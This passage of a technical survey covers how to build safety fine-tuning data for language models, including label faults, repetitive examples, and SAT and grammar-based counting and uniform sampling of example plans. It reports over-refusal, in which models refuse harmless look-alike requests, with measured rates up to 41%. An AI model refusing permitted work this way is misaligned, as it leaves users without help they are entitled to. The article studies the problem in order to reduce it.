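# Generating safety fine-tuning data with guaranteed constraints and diversity

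## Safety training sets and the guarantees one can ask of them

Developers first train a large language model to continue text from a huge body of writing. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that it behaves as an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and be honest.

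Supervised fine-tuning makes one target response y more probable for each prompt x. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) after the prompt and the earlier part of the response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual mixture as ordinary instructions with good answers, plus a small share of toxic prompts with refusals. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and found that a few hundred, about 3%, made the model substantially safer. Another common method, direct preference optimisation, uses two responses per prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Neither method includes a check that the target response is good, so training moves the model toward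 bad targets as well as good ones.

Safety data come in three kinds. Refusal data pair a harmful request with a response that declines it. For example, the response to a request for a guide to breaking into a house might decline and suggest a locksmith if the user is locked out of their own home. Harmlessness data pair a request that sounds dangerous or touches a sensitive subject with a helpful, harmless answer. For example, the answer to "How can I kill weeds?" should suggest using mulch and pulling weeds after rain. Honesty data teach the model to give the information it has and admit what it lacks. For example, the response to a question about what a stranger ate this morning should be that the model has no way of knowing.

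Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Under their newer training, a model can answer directly, give a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or refuse with a brief reason and point to alternatives. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for its models' conduct, also calls for refusal or safe completion for some categories of instruction.

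Safety training can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it looks like a harmful one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast a question about how to shoot someone with a question about where to shoot a good photo. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal appear when they added too many safety examples. Over-refusal is a real drawback. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, states that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". Current models differ widely in how often they over-refuse. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, rewrote harmful prompts into benign ones in 60 languages and found that Gemma-4-31B refused 3.2% of them and GPT-OSS-20B 31.8%. A low over-refusal rate does not show that a model handles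 harmful requests well. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

### Why machines write the data, and what goes wrong

Human writers are slow and expensive, and the cost grows with each added language and policy. Neuwinger and colleagues note that native speakers are hard to recruit for such sensitive work. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, add that an organisation with its own rules, for instance on what a chatbot may tell customers about competitors, is unlikely to find a ready-made dataset that fits them.

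Language models are also used to write safety data. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write safe responses to 2,000 questions, then reviewed them by hand. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. Large developers use similar methods. Yuan and colleagues have a reasoning model write target responses with the safety policy in its prompt, and a second model filters out the unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes how Claude constructs conversations, responses and rankings for training later versions. *GR-SAP* (2026) notes that developers rarely release the original safety data with a model, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how much of it models wrote.

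Two faults recur in the safety training sets that researchers can inspect. The first is that examples break the rules they are expected to follow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response in 92,840 preference pairs from two widely used sets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Only 11.8% of the pairs met the paper's criterion of a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. Much of this is because the pairs were labelled under different rules from the one later users assumed. PKU-SafeRLHF labels mark the safer of two responses, which may still be harmful, and "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful.

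Baracaldo and colleagues observe that a model asked for "unsafe" prompts relies on its training rather than the policy at hand, and that naive generation often produces benign prompts. A model trained on refusals to those benign prompts learns to over-refuse.

The other fault is that many examples are nearly the same. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares roughly 100,000 responses from each of three safety sets with 100,000 general ones. Distinct two-word sequences were 0.205 of all two-word sequences in the general data, 0.152 in WildGuardMix, 0.103 in the safety part of the Tülu 3 mixture and 0.048 in WildJailbreak. (The abstract gives 0.048 for safety data in general, but that figure is for WildJailbreak alone.) Much of the repetition comes from stock apologies. Liu and colleagues think this repetition causes over-refusal,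 since a model can fit such data by memorising the apology. That is plausible, but their training runs varied the share of safety data and not its repetitiveness, so they do not isolate the cause.

### Rules for each example, targets for the set

The two faults call for different remedies. A hard constraint is a rule that every example must obey. Baracaldo and colleagues write theirs as lists of what a reply "cannot contain". For a policy on underage drinking, the list includes ways around age verification. Such a rule can be checked one example at a time, and deleting examples never breaks it.

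A set-level target is a requirement on the whole dataset, for instance that each topic make up at least 10% of it. Such a target can't be checked one example at a time, and deleting examples can break it. If a set has 1,000 examples, 125 on each of eight topics, and a filter removes 60 examples about self-harm, that topic's share falls from 12.5% to 6.9%. The set then misses the target even if every remaining example is faultless. Losses can cluster like this in practice. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) reports that a language model classifying 200 prompts failed to return usable output for eight, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm.

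Coverage and diversity are separate set-level targets. Coverage is the share of required values, or combinations of values, that appear in the set. Diversity is how varied the examples are by some stated measure, such as entropy or the distance between texts. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example with 200 possible combinations and a budget that reaches 100 of them. Coverage is then 0.5, and writing more variants within those 100 raises local diversity without changing coverage. Conversely, a set can cover every topic but have little diversity if its examples all repeat the same sentence with one noun changed.

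Coverage and diversity also need different methods. *VISA* (2026), a system that builds training data for models that read images, raises coverage by sampling constraint types less often when they are already common in its accepted data. For diversity, it drafts several candidate instructions and keeps the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the existing pool. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply similar targets to the rules themselves. They draw small specifications of 8 to 13 rules from a longer document. Each draw must include every stage of handling a request, limit the proportion of rules that encourage a behaviour, and spread over subject areas and semantic clusters. They do this because plain prompting tends to give repetitive examples that follow the source document only loosely.

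A diversity figure means little unless we know how diversity was measured. In the harmful prompts of Neuwinger and colleagues, about 70% of the names and terms that fill the slots are distinct, but up to 15 prompts per seed and language share three sentence frames. The same data would look repetitive if diversity were measured by counting sentence patterns.

### An example specification

One way to control both kinds of requirement is to fix a plan, a short formal description of one example, before a person or model writes the text. A small invented specification with six attributes illustrates this.

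| Attribute | Values | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8 | violence, self-harm, drugs, hacking, fraud, harassment, privacy, dangerous chemicals |
| Intent | 2 | harmful, benign look-alike |
| Framing | 4 | plain question, fiction, study, professional need |
| Language | 5 | English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili |
| Setting | 3 | chat, chat with system prompt, chat with tools |
| Response | 3 | refuse with reasons, safe partial help, full answer |

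A system prompt is a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, and tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search. The specification has three hard constraints:

1. A harmful request never gets a full answer.
2. A benign look-alike always gets a full answer.
3. The tools setting occurs only in English.

Without the rules there are 8 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 2,880 combinations. The rules exclude many of them, and a solver can count the rest when there are too many rules to do it by hand.

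The plan (fraud, benign look-alike, fiction, Spanish, chat, full answer) is allowed. It might produce a novelist's question, in Spanish, about how a con man in a story wins his victim's trust. Changing the response to "refuse with reasons" would break the second rule. A set-level target for the same specification could require each of the 40 topic-language pairs to appear at least once. Targets can also conflict with rules. For example, no set can cover the tools setting in all five languages, because the third rule forbids it in four of them.

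The second rule is cruder than real policies. Neuwinger and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the benign prompts in their training track as "bounded", meaning that a useful answer must still leave out some details.

### The plan, the text and the trained model

A guarantee can apply at three levels: the plans, the prompts and responses written from them, and the behaviour of the model after training. A guarantee at one level does not by itself extend to the next. For example, even if every plan obeys the rules, the text is guaranteed to obey them only if it matches its plan.

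Lyu and Rahmani report figures for all three in one system, although it works in the opposite direction. A language model extracts attributes from existing prompts and responses, and eight hand-written rules turn these attributes into verdicts such as "justified refusal". Ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible assignments. Using a solver, Lyu and Rahmani confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts ever apply to the same assignment, and by full enumeration they found 476 assignments that no rule covers.

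The generated text is less reliable. On prompts where the output was usable and six human raters clearly favoured one answer, the language model's agreement with them ranged from 76% (on whether a request asks for actionable steps) to 100% (on whether it has a fictional framing, with only 12 positive cases). Nobody checked the attributes of the responses against human judgement. Lyu and Rahmani then trained a model on the resulting 465 preference pairs. It refused 85% of 655 toxic prompts, but also 41% of 1,319 benign prompts that resembled toxic ones. They do not claim that their labels improved either rate, and the consistency of the eight rules gave no reason to expect the 41% rate.

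For the step from plan to text, the most telling figures on safety data come from Neuwinger and colleagues, who asked safety experts fluent in 11 languages to review their prompts. The experts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. They often rejected a benign label because a softened or fictional version of a prompt still read as harmful. The over-refusal rates measured on such prompts may therefore be too high. Under the example specification, a plan with benign intent requires a full answer. If the prompt written from that plan is in fact harmful, the set trains the model to answer a harmful request in full, even though the plan satisfies every rule.

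Outside safety, *Fine-T2I* (2026), a set of prompts for image generators, offers no guarantee that its planned attributes match the prompts. Some plans contradicted themselves, asking for both fewer than ten words and a long passage of lettering. Better rules would remove such plans, but no rule about plans can ensure that the writer follows a sound one.

### Proofs, statistical bounds and verdicts

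Guarantees also differ in whether they rest on proofs or samples. A proof covers every case in a formal description, as with the 5,120 assignments, but nothing outside it. Proofs therefore suit plans, and they apply to the text only where a rule is purely formal, such as a length limit. A proof cannot establish whether a paragraph would help a burglar, because that is not a formal question. Claims about a trained model's behaviour rest on samples because nobody can list all the prompts that users will send.

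A statistical bound is a range for the rate of some property in a population, calculated from a random sample that someone has checked. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports an audit of 300 responses in which an automatic judge of refusals matched the settled human labels 88.7% of the time, with a 95% interval from 85.3% to 91.7%. On Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters, agreement was only 77.5%. If reviewers draw 300 examples at random and find no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is still about 1%, so a set of 100,000 could contain up to roughly 1,000 bad examples.

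The weakest support for a guarantee is a verifier's judgment that an example obeys a rule. The verifier can be a program, a classifier, a language model or a person. In the pipeline of Baracaldo and colleagues, a classifier called Granite Guardian keeps the prompts it rates unsafe and the responses it rates safe. For most rules about content, such a judgment is the only check. Its reliability depends on the verifier's error rate, which audits have to measure separately. Getting the same judgment twice adds little assurance. Lyu and Rahmani could recompute all 465 of their labels exactly from stored attributes, but they note that this makes the labels reproducible without showing that they are correct.

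## Proofs about counting and drawing from the allowed examples

A developer who has written rules for plans will usually want to count the plans the rules allow and then draw some at random. The count is the most plans a dataset can contain without repeats. Drawing at random means the plans aren't chosen by the language model, which tends to repeat itself.

Both tasks are easy for the small example specification. With dozens of attributes and hundreds of rules, there are too many allowed plans to list, but some algorithms can still count them and draw from them with proven limits on their error. Computer scientists developed these algorithms mostly to test chips and software. The proofs also hold for plans because they apply to any set of yes-or-no constraints.

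### The example specification in 13 bits

Solvers work on variables with two values, so each attribute has to become a group of bits. The eight topics need 3 bits, the two intents 1, the four framings 2, the five languages 3, the three settings 2 and the three kinds of response 2. That makes 13 bits and 2¹³ = 8,192 assignments. Many of these don't correspond to any combination of attribute values. For example, the five languages use only five of the eight patterns that 3 bits can form.

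The rules then become a formula in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Let h be 1 for a harmful request, and let the response bits r₁r₂ be 00 for a refusal with reasons, 01 for safe partial help and 10 for a full answer. The clause (¬h ∨ ¬r₁) means a harmful request never gets a full answer, and (h ∨ r₁) means a benign look-alike always gets one. The clause (¬r₁ ∨ ¬r₂) removes the unused pattern 11. If the setting bits s₁s₂ are 10 for tools and the language bits l₁l₂l₃ are 000 for English, the rule that tools occur only in English takes three clauses: (¬s₁ ∨ ¬l₁), (¬s₁ ∨ ¬l₂) and (¬s₁ ∨ ¬l₃). Three more clauses remove the unused patterns for setting and language, for a total of nine.

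The number of assignments that satisfy a formula is its model count. ("Model" here means a solution, not a language model.) We can calculate it by hand for this formula. Topic and framing are free, which gives 8 × 4 = 32 combinations. A harmful request has two possible responses and a benign look-alike has one, which gives 3 pairs. Each of the five languages can go with either of the two chat settings, and English can also go with tools, which gives 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 pairs. The model count is 32 × 3 × 11 = 1,056, or 37% of the 2,880 combinations possible without the rules.

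The multiplication works because no rule links one of these three groups to another. Suppose the developer adds a rule that self-harm examples may occur only in English and Spanish, because no reviewer reads the other languages. Self-harm plans must then be counted separately. The other seven topics have 7 × 4 × 3 × 11 = 924 plans and self-harm has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, for a total of 984. With a few hundred overlapping rules, there are too many separate cases to count by hand.

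### What a uniform draw contains

A uniform draw gives each of the 1,056 plans the same probability, but the values of an attribute can still get different shares. The tools setting appears in 96 plans, so it gets 1/11 of the set (9.1%), while each chat setting gets 5/11. Harmful requests get 2/3 because they have two allowed responses and benign look-alikes have one. English gets 3/11 and every other language gets 2/11.

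Nobody chose these shares, and they depend on how finely the specification divides its categories. If the developer splits "refuse with reasons" into a short and a long version, harmful requests have three allowed responses and their share rises to 3/4, although the policy hasn't changed. A developer who wants particular shares has to set them as targets for the whole set.

There is still a case for uniform draws. In *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) argue for them in chip testing because nobody knows in advance where the bugs are, so every legal input is as likely as any other to expose one. The same reasoning applies to a developer who doesn't know which plans a model will handle badly. It weakens once the developer learns, say from user reports, that some combinations cause more trouble than others.

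### From counts to draws and back

Exact counting also makes it possible to draw uniformly. Of the 1,056 plans, 704 are harmful, so the sampler picks "harmful" with probability 704/1,056. If it does, it counts how many of those 704 plans have each value of the next bit, picks a value in proportion to those counts, and continues until every bit is set. When these probabilities are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every complete plan has probability exactly 1/1,056. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Smarch that works this way.

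Random sampling can also be used to estimate a count. If about two-thirds of a large random sample of plans is harmful, the total is about 1.5 times the number of harmful plans. Sampling only harmful plans then estimates what share of them belongs to a smaller group, and so on down to a single plan, after which the ratios can be multiplied to estimate the total. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that for many problems, including this one, near-uniform sampling and approximate counting are about equally hard. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (Meel, Vardi and colleagues, 2015) calls this a key result. This link explains why the same few ideas are used for both tasks below.

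### Why exact counting is hard

The simplest way to draw a plan is to toss 13 coins and start again if the result breaks a rule. This works well for the example specification, where about one attempt in eight succeeds (1,056 out of 8,192) and the result is exactly uniform. It becomes impractical when allowed combinations are rare. Zeyen and colleagues mention JHipster, a web-development tool with 45 optional features and 26,256 valid configurations. Since 45 yes-or-no choices have about 35 trillion combinations, coin tossing would find a valid one about once in 1.3 billion attempts.

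There is strong evidence that no method works quickly on every formula, even one that exploits the structure of the rules. The question "does any plan obey all these rules?" belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The class #P contains the matching counting problems. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the solutions of a formula is "#P-hard", meaning as hard as anything in #P. As *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (Meel and Akshay, 2020) notes, Toda later proved that a single exact count would be enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes that starts with NP and, as far as anyone knows, gets harder at each level.

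Even simple formulas can be hard to count. Each of the nine clauses in the example has only two variables, and for formulas of that kind an algorithm can quickly find a solution if one exists. Yet Hecher and Lanzinger (2025), in *From Alternation to FPRAS*, point out that no efficient algorithm can even approximate the number of solutions for all such formulas, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. This is a worst-case result, and the example is trivial to count, as are many formulas that people write in practice.

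The difficulty of counting also depends on the form of the rules. A formula in disjunctive normal form is a list of patterns, and an assignment is a solution if it matches at least one of them. A policy in this form would read "an example is allowed if it fits any of these templates". Burkhardt and Harris (2026) note in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* that efficient approximation algorithms exist for lists of patterns, while even estimating the count is NP-hard for lists of clauses. Most safety policies are lists of prohibitions that must all hold, so they take the harder form, a list of clauses.

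### Counting by cells

Approximate counters accept a small chance of a wrong answer and some error in the right ones. If N is the true count and c the estimate, the guarantee has the form

Pr[ N/(1+ε) ≤ c ≤ (1+ε)N ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the tolerance and 1 − δ is the confidence. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the estimate for the example specification must lie between 704 and 1,584 with at least 80% probability.

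Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) introduced the counter ApproxMC in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*. It uses random parity constraints to divide the solutions into cells of similar size, counts the solutions in one cell by listing them, and multiplies that count by the number of cells to estimate the total. For each constraint, the algorithm includes each variable with probability 1/2, then chooses with equal probability whether the sum of the included bits must be odd or even. For example, a constraint might require the intent bit, the second topic bit and the first language bit to add up to an odd number.

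Random parity matters because splitting on a fixed bit can be lopsided. Splitting the plans on the tools bit would leave either 1/11 or 10/11 of them, and nobody could tell which without already knowing the count. A random parity constraint keeps each plan with probability exactly one half, and whether one plan survives gives no information about whether another does. It follows, according to Meel and Akshay, that m constraints reduce N solutions to a cell of expected size N/2ᵐ, and the variance of the cell's size is at most N/2ᵐ. Here, four constraints leave about 1,056/16 = 66 plans, with a standard deviation of at most about 8.

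The whole procedure runs as follows, with the numbers for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.2:

1. Compute the largest cell that counts as small, 2⌈3√e(1 + 1/ε)²⌉, which is 90.
2. Ask a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to formulas, for up to 91 solutions. If there are no more than 90 in all, report the exact number and stop.
3. Otherwise add random parity constraints, first one, then a fresh set of two, and so on, until the solver finds at least one solution and no more than 90. Three constraints leave about 132 plans, which is too many. Four leave about 66.
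4. Multiply the size of the cell by the number of cells. If the cell holds 61 plans, the estimate is 61 × 2⁴ = 976.
5. Repeat the procedure ⌈35 log₂(3/δ)⌉ = 137 times and report the median.

A single run can give a bad estimate if it picks an unusual cell. The median is bad only if about half the runs are, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. The constants in these formulas are chosen to make the proof work, and actual errors are much smaller than the proven bound. When Meel and colleagues compared ApproxMC with exact counts, where those were available, its estimates were within 4% at a requested tolerance of 75%.

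This is consistent with the hardness results, because ApproxMC needs only a modest number of calls to the solver, but each call could take exponential time. In practice, modern SAT solvers quickly handle many formulas with millions of variables, which makes ApproxMC fast on those formulas, but it also fails when the solver occasionally does.

Long parity constraints slow the solver more than anything else. A random constraint includes half the variables on average, so a formula with 100,000 variables gets constraints with about 50,000 terms. Often most variables are redundant. In the example, r₁ is always the opposite of h, so the other 12 bits determine the whole plan and the constraints can ignore r₁. Chakraborty and colleagues' largest benchmark in 2014 had 486,193 variables, but 31 of them determined the rest, so the constraints shrank to 16 terms on average. Meel and Akshay shortened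 them further by including each variable with a lower probability in later constraints. They proved that the guarantee still holds and found significant speed-ups on 1,893 benchmarks.

### Drawing one plan from a cell

The sampler UniGen, from the 2014 paper, uses the same cells. It first uses a rough count from ApproxMC to work out how many parity constraints will make a cell small enough to list. Then it adds that many constraints, lists the plans in the resulting cell and picks one at random. Each plan has the same chance of satisfying the random constraints, so the only source of bias is that a plan in a crowded cell is less likely to be picked than a plan in a sparse one. UniGen limits this bias by rejecting cells that are too large or too small. It tries a few neighbouring numbers of constraints and reports failure if none gives an acceptable cell.

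Chakraborty and colleagues proved that for any tolerance ε above 1.71 and any solution y,

1/((1+ε)(N−1)) ≤ Pr[UniGen returns y] ≤ (1+ε)/(N−1),

and that a call succeeds with probability at least 0.62. In their tests nearly every call succeeded.

This guarantee is looser than "near-uniform" suggests. Their experiments used ε = 6. For the example specification, that puts the probability of each plan between 1 in 7,385 and 1 in 151, so the theorem would permit one plan to be 49 times as likely as another. Tools make up 9.1% of the plans, but the theorem alone allows the chance that a call returns a plan with tools to be anything from about 1.3% to 64%. The theorem does rule out an allowed plan having no chance, or almost none, of being returned.

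### Do the samplers behave as the proofs promise?

In practice UniGen's output is far more even. Chakraborty and colleagues drew four million solutions of a formula that has 16,384, or about 244 draws per solution, and did the same with a sampler that was uniform by construction. The two sets of frequencies were nearly indistinguishable. XORSample', an older sampler without a comparable guarantee, did much worse on the same formula. *Sampling Techniques for Boolean Satisfiability* (2014) reports that it found only 15,612 of the solutions, returning 15 of them more than 5,500 times each and over 250 just once. In a safety dataset, the 772 missing solutions would be plans that obey every rule but never appear.

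Such direct tests need several draws per solution, which is impossible for a formula with billions of solutions. Barbarik, a statistical test for samplers, avoids this problem by comparing a sampler with a trusted reference sampler. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) applied a later version of Barbarik to samplers that give some solutions more weight than others. The test accepted the weighted form of UniGen on all 35 benchmarks that UniGen could sample, and rejected a heuristic sampler on 68 of 72.

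Zeyen and colleagues object that a test of this kind is only as good as its reference, and that a sampler can pass one test while failing others. For example, a generator that alternates strictly between 0 and 1 produces the right number of each but is not random. They ran five tests on seven samplers and judged only UniGen3, the third version of UniGen, to be uniform. SPUR failed, even though its algorithm also has a proof of uniformity. The proof covers the algorithm and not the code, so a bug could explain the failure, but the tests might also be flawed.

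CMSGen, a popular sampler, did not pass either. Its developers adjusted its settings until Barbarik accepted it, so its later passes on Barbarik are weak evidence. CMSGen repeatedly picks a random variable, gives it a random value and works out which other values the rules then force. Every result obeys the rules, but the procedure doesn't make them equally likely. On the example formula, a sampler that did just this would choose tools 19.4% of the time, more than twice the uniform share, because the tools bit often gets its value before any language bit has ruled tools out, and half the time that value is 1.

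With a specification this small, a developer can test a sampler directly instead of relying on a proof. A standard goodness-of-fit test needs about five draws per solution, so 5,280 draws would be enough for all 1,056 plans.

### Where the tools stand

*CSB* (Shaw and Meel, 2026) gives the best recent comparison. It combines several of these programs in one tool and tests them on 661 formulas from cryptography and software analysis, with an hour for each. ApproxMC counted 640 of the formulas at a tolerance of 0.8 and a confidence of 80%, while the best exact counter, Ganak, counted 418. For sampling, UniGen succeeded on 641 formulas and CMSGen on 660, taking on average 284 seconds and 6.6 seconds respectively to produce 500 solutions. Finding a small set of variables that determines the rest let ApproxMC count 473 more formulas than it did without that step.

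CSB also makes the rules easier to write. A developer can declare an attribute as a small whole number and use comparisons and arithmetic, for instance to require that a language code be below 5 or that the turns in a conversation add up to no more than eight. CSB translates these rules into clauses. It can also count the combinations of selected attributes alone. In the example, counting only language and setting gives 11, so a dataset under these rules can contain at most 11 different pairs of language and setting.

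Other recent work gains speed by weakening or dropping guarantees. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) notes that the seventh version of ApproxMC is faster than the sixth, but that its proof holds only for tolerances above 1, so an estimate may be off by more than a factor of two. The sampler in *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) runs thousands of random searches at once on a graphics processor and discards any that reach a contradiction. It is 83 to 1,571 times faster than CMSGen, depending on the benchmarks. It passed Barbarik's test on every circuit tested, but it has no proof of uniformity.

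Chip designers need this speed because they test enormous numbers of inputs, but for safety data a language model also has to write and check each example. That probably takes longer than drawing a solution with UniGen, which works out at just over half a second on average in Shaw and Meel's tests. Their formulas were also much larger than a typical plan, with 22 variables of around 27 bits each on average, whereas most attributes of a plan need three or four bits. There is little reason to give up the guarantee for plans of this size. An exact counter will often be enough, and then the draws can be exactly uniform.

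### Counting the strings of a grammar

A formula describes a fixed number of attributes, but text varies in length and has nested parts, so a grammar suits it better. A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. A derivation is a complete series of replacements that ends in finished text.

As an example, take 12 direct questions, such as "How can I kill weeds?", and three polite wrappers, such as "I hope you don't mind my asking:". The grammar has a symbol R for a request and W for a wrapper:

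R → q₁ | q₂ | … | q₁₂ | W R

W → w₁ | w₂ | w₃

A request is either a direct question or a wrapper followed by another request, so a request can have any number of wrappers. Suppose the developer allows at most three.

To count derivations, it helps to put the grammar in a standard form in which every rule turns a symbol A either into one piece of finished text or into two further symbols, B and C. The grammar above already has this form if each question and each wrapper counts as one piece. Write c_A(n) for the number of ways to derive n pieces from A. Then c_A(1) is the number of rules that turn A directly into a finished piece, and for n greater than 1

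c_A(n) = Σ c_B(k) · c_C(n − k),

where the sum runs over all rules A → B C and all k from 1 to n − 1. Each term counts the ways to get the first k pieces from B and the remaining n − k from C. A computer can fill in a table of these numbers from the shortest length upwards in polynomial time.

The table can also be used to draw derivations uniformly. To derive n pieces from A, the sampler picks a rule A → B C and a split k with probability c_B(k) · c_C(n − k)/c_A(n), then does the same for B and C. When these probabilities are multiplied together, the fractions cancel, as with the bits of a formula, so every derivation of that length has the same probability. *Random Grammar-based Testing for Covering All Non-Terminals* (Dreyfus, Héam and Kouchnarenko, 2013) describes this method using the size of the derivation tree instead of the length of the text.

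For the polite questions, c_R(1) = 12 and each further piece triples the count, which gives 12, 36, 108 and 324 strings, or 480 in total. The table below compares a uniform draw with two alternatives.

| Wrappers | Strings | Uniform over strings | Coin toss before each wrapper | Number of wrappers chosen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 36 | 7.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 108 | 22.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
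| 3 | 324 | 67.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Uniform draws favour the kinds of text with the most variants, which in a grammar are nearly always the longest and most nested. Two-thirds of this set would be questions with three layers of politeness, which hardly anyone would type. A sample of 100 has an 8% chance of containing no plain questions.

A probabilistic grammar attaches a probability to each rule. The simplest version tosses a coin before each wrapper, which makes short questions common. In grammars with more recursion, the lengths can vary wildly. DuSell and Chiang (2020) met this problem when they generated training strings for small neural networks in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs*. They first chose a length uniformly from a range such as 40 to 80, then drew a string of exactly that length using a table like the one for c_A(n), but with total probabilities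 instead of counts. The last column applies this method to the polite questions.

Random draws also produce duplicates, which matters if the dataset should contain none. With uniform draws, one can discard the repeats, and even collecting all 480 strings takes only about 3,240 draws on average. *Non-redundant random generation from weighted context-free languages* (Ponty, 2018) shows that with unequal probabilities, the number of draws needed to get the rarest strings can grow exponentially with the number of distinct strings required. Ponty's algorithm avoids these extra draws by subtracting the weight of the strings it has already produced from each choice, so that it never produces them again.

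### When one string has several derivations

The recursion counts derivations, but a developer cares about strings. The two counts are equal only if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that each string has exactly one derivation. A developer can easily make the grammar ambiguous, for example by sorting the 12 questions into two lists, one on gardening and one on dangerous chemicals, and putting the question about weeds in both. The 12 direct questions then have 13 derivations, and the 480 strings have 520. The question about weeds gets 2/13 of the draws (15.4%) when it should get 1/12 (8.3%).

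Deleting one entry fixes this grammar, but other grammars have far more surplus derivations. Dreyfus and colleagues illustrate their method with a grammar in which X can become X X, a or b. A string of ten letters has 4,862 derivations in that grammar, one for each way of grouping the letters into nested pairs. Some grammars cannot be rewritten to remove ambiguity, and no algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous.

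For a long time nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could approximate the number of distinct strings for ambiguous grammars. In *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, Meel and de Colnet (2024) proved that one can. For any grammar and any length n, their algorithm returns an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true number with probability at least 1 − δ. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the grammar, n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The result also gives a near-uniform sampler, which rarely fails and draws each string with a probability within a factor of 1 ± ε of uniform. Hecher and Lanzinger extend the counting result from strings of length exactly n to all strings up to length n.

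The algorithm works upwards from the smallest parts of the grammar and keeps a small random sample of the strings that each part can produce. Where the grammar joins two parts, the algorithm joins their samples and thins out the result. Where the grammar offers a choice between two parts, both might produce the same string, so the algorithm keeps a string from the second part only if the first could not have produced it. Each string can therefore enter the sample in only one way, however many derivations it has, and the rate of thinning at the top of the grammar gives the estimated count. The samples are not independent, and most of the proof shows that this does little harm.

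This algorithm is too slow to run in practice. Its running-time bound contains n¹⁵ times the fourteenth power of the size of the grammar's internal representation, or about 10⁴³ steps for strings of ten pieces and a representation of size 100. Since no other general algorithm is known, approximate counting for grammars is efficient only in principle. For formulas, it is infeasible in the worst case, but ApproxMC works on most of the formulas people give it. A developer who needs uniform strings today is better off writing an unambiguous grammar and using the simple recursion.

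### Which safety rules fit

A formula suits rules that link attributes with a limited number of values. The example specification's three rules and Lyu and Rahmani's eight are all of this kind. A grammar suits rules about order and nesting. It can require that a system prompt come before the user's first message, or that every tool call have a matching result even when calls are nested. Some rules fit these two forms only partly or not at all.

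| Rule | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The tools setting occurs only in English | A formula |
| A conversation has at most six turns, or at most three without a system prompt | A formula with small whole numbers |
| Every tool call has a matching result | A grammar |
| The response names the same medicine as the request | Either, for a fixed list of medicines; no context-free grammar can do it for arbitrary names |
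| The request is a benign look-alike | A formula can fix the label, but only a verifier can judge the text |
| The response gives no real help to an attacker | Only a verifier |

Whether a response helps an attacker depends on what it means, what the attacker already knows and what else is easy to find. A developer can add a fourteenth bit named "helps an attacker" and a clause that sets it to 0. Every plan then has the right value, and the model count is still 1,056, but the bit is only an instruction to whoever writes the text. The intent bit is also only an instruction, though it seems more reliable because two of the three rules depend on it. Neuwinger and colleagues' experts often rejected labels like the intent bit.

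The count has a similar weakness as a measure of variety. Two plans that differ only in framing, one for study and one for professional need, count as separate solutions of the formula, but a language model could easily write the same question about household chemicals for both.

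## Proofs about coverage and diversity targets

Under uniform draws, 9.1% of the example specification's plans are in the tools setting and two-thirds are for harmful requests. A developer who wants other shares can set targets, but the rules make some targets impossible. For several kinds of target, the developer can identify the impossible ones just by counting the allowed plans.

### Control improvisation

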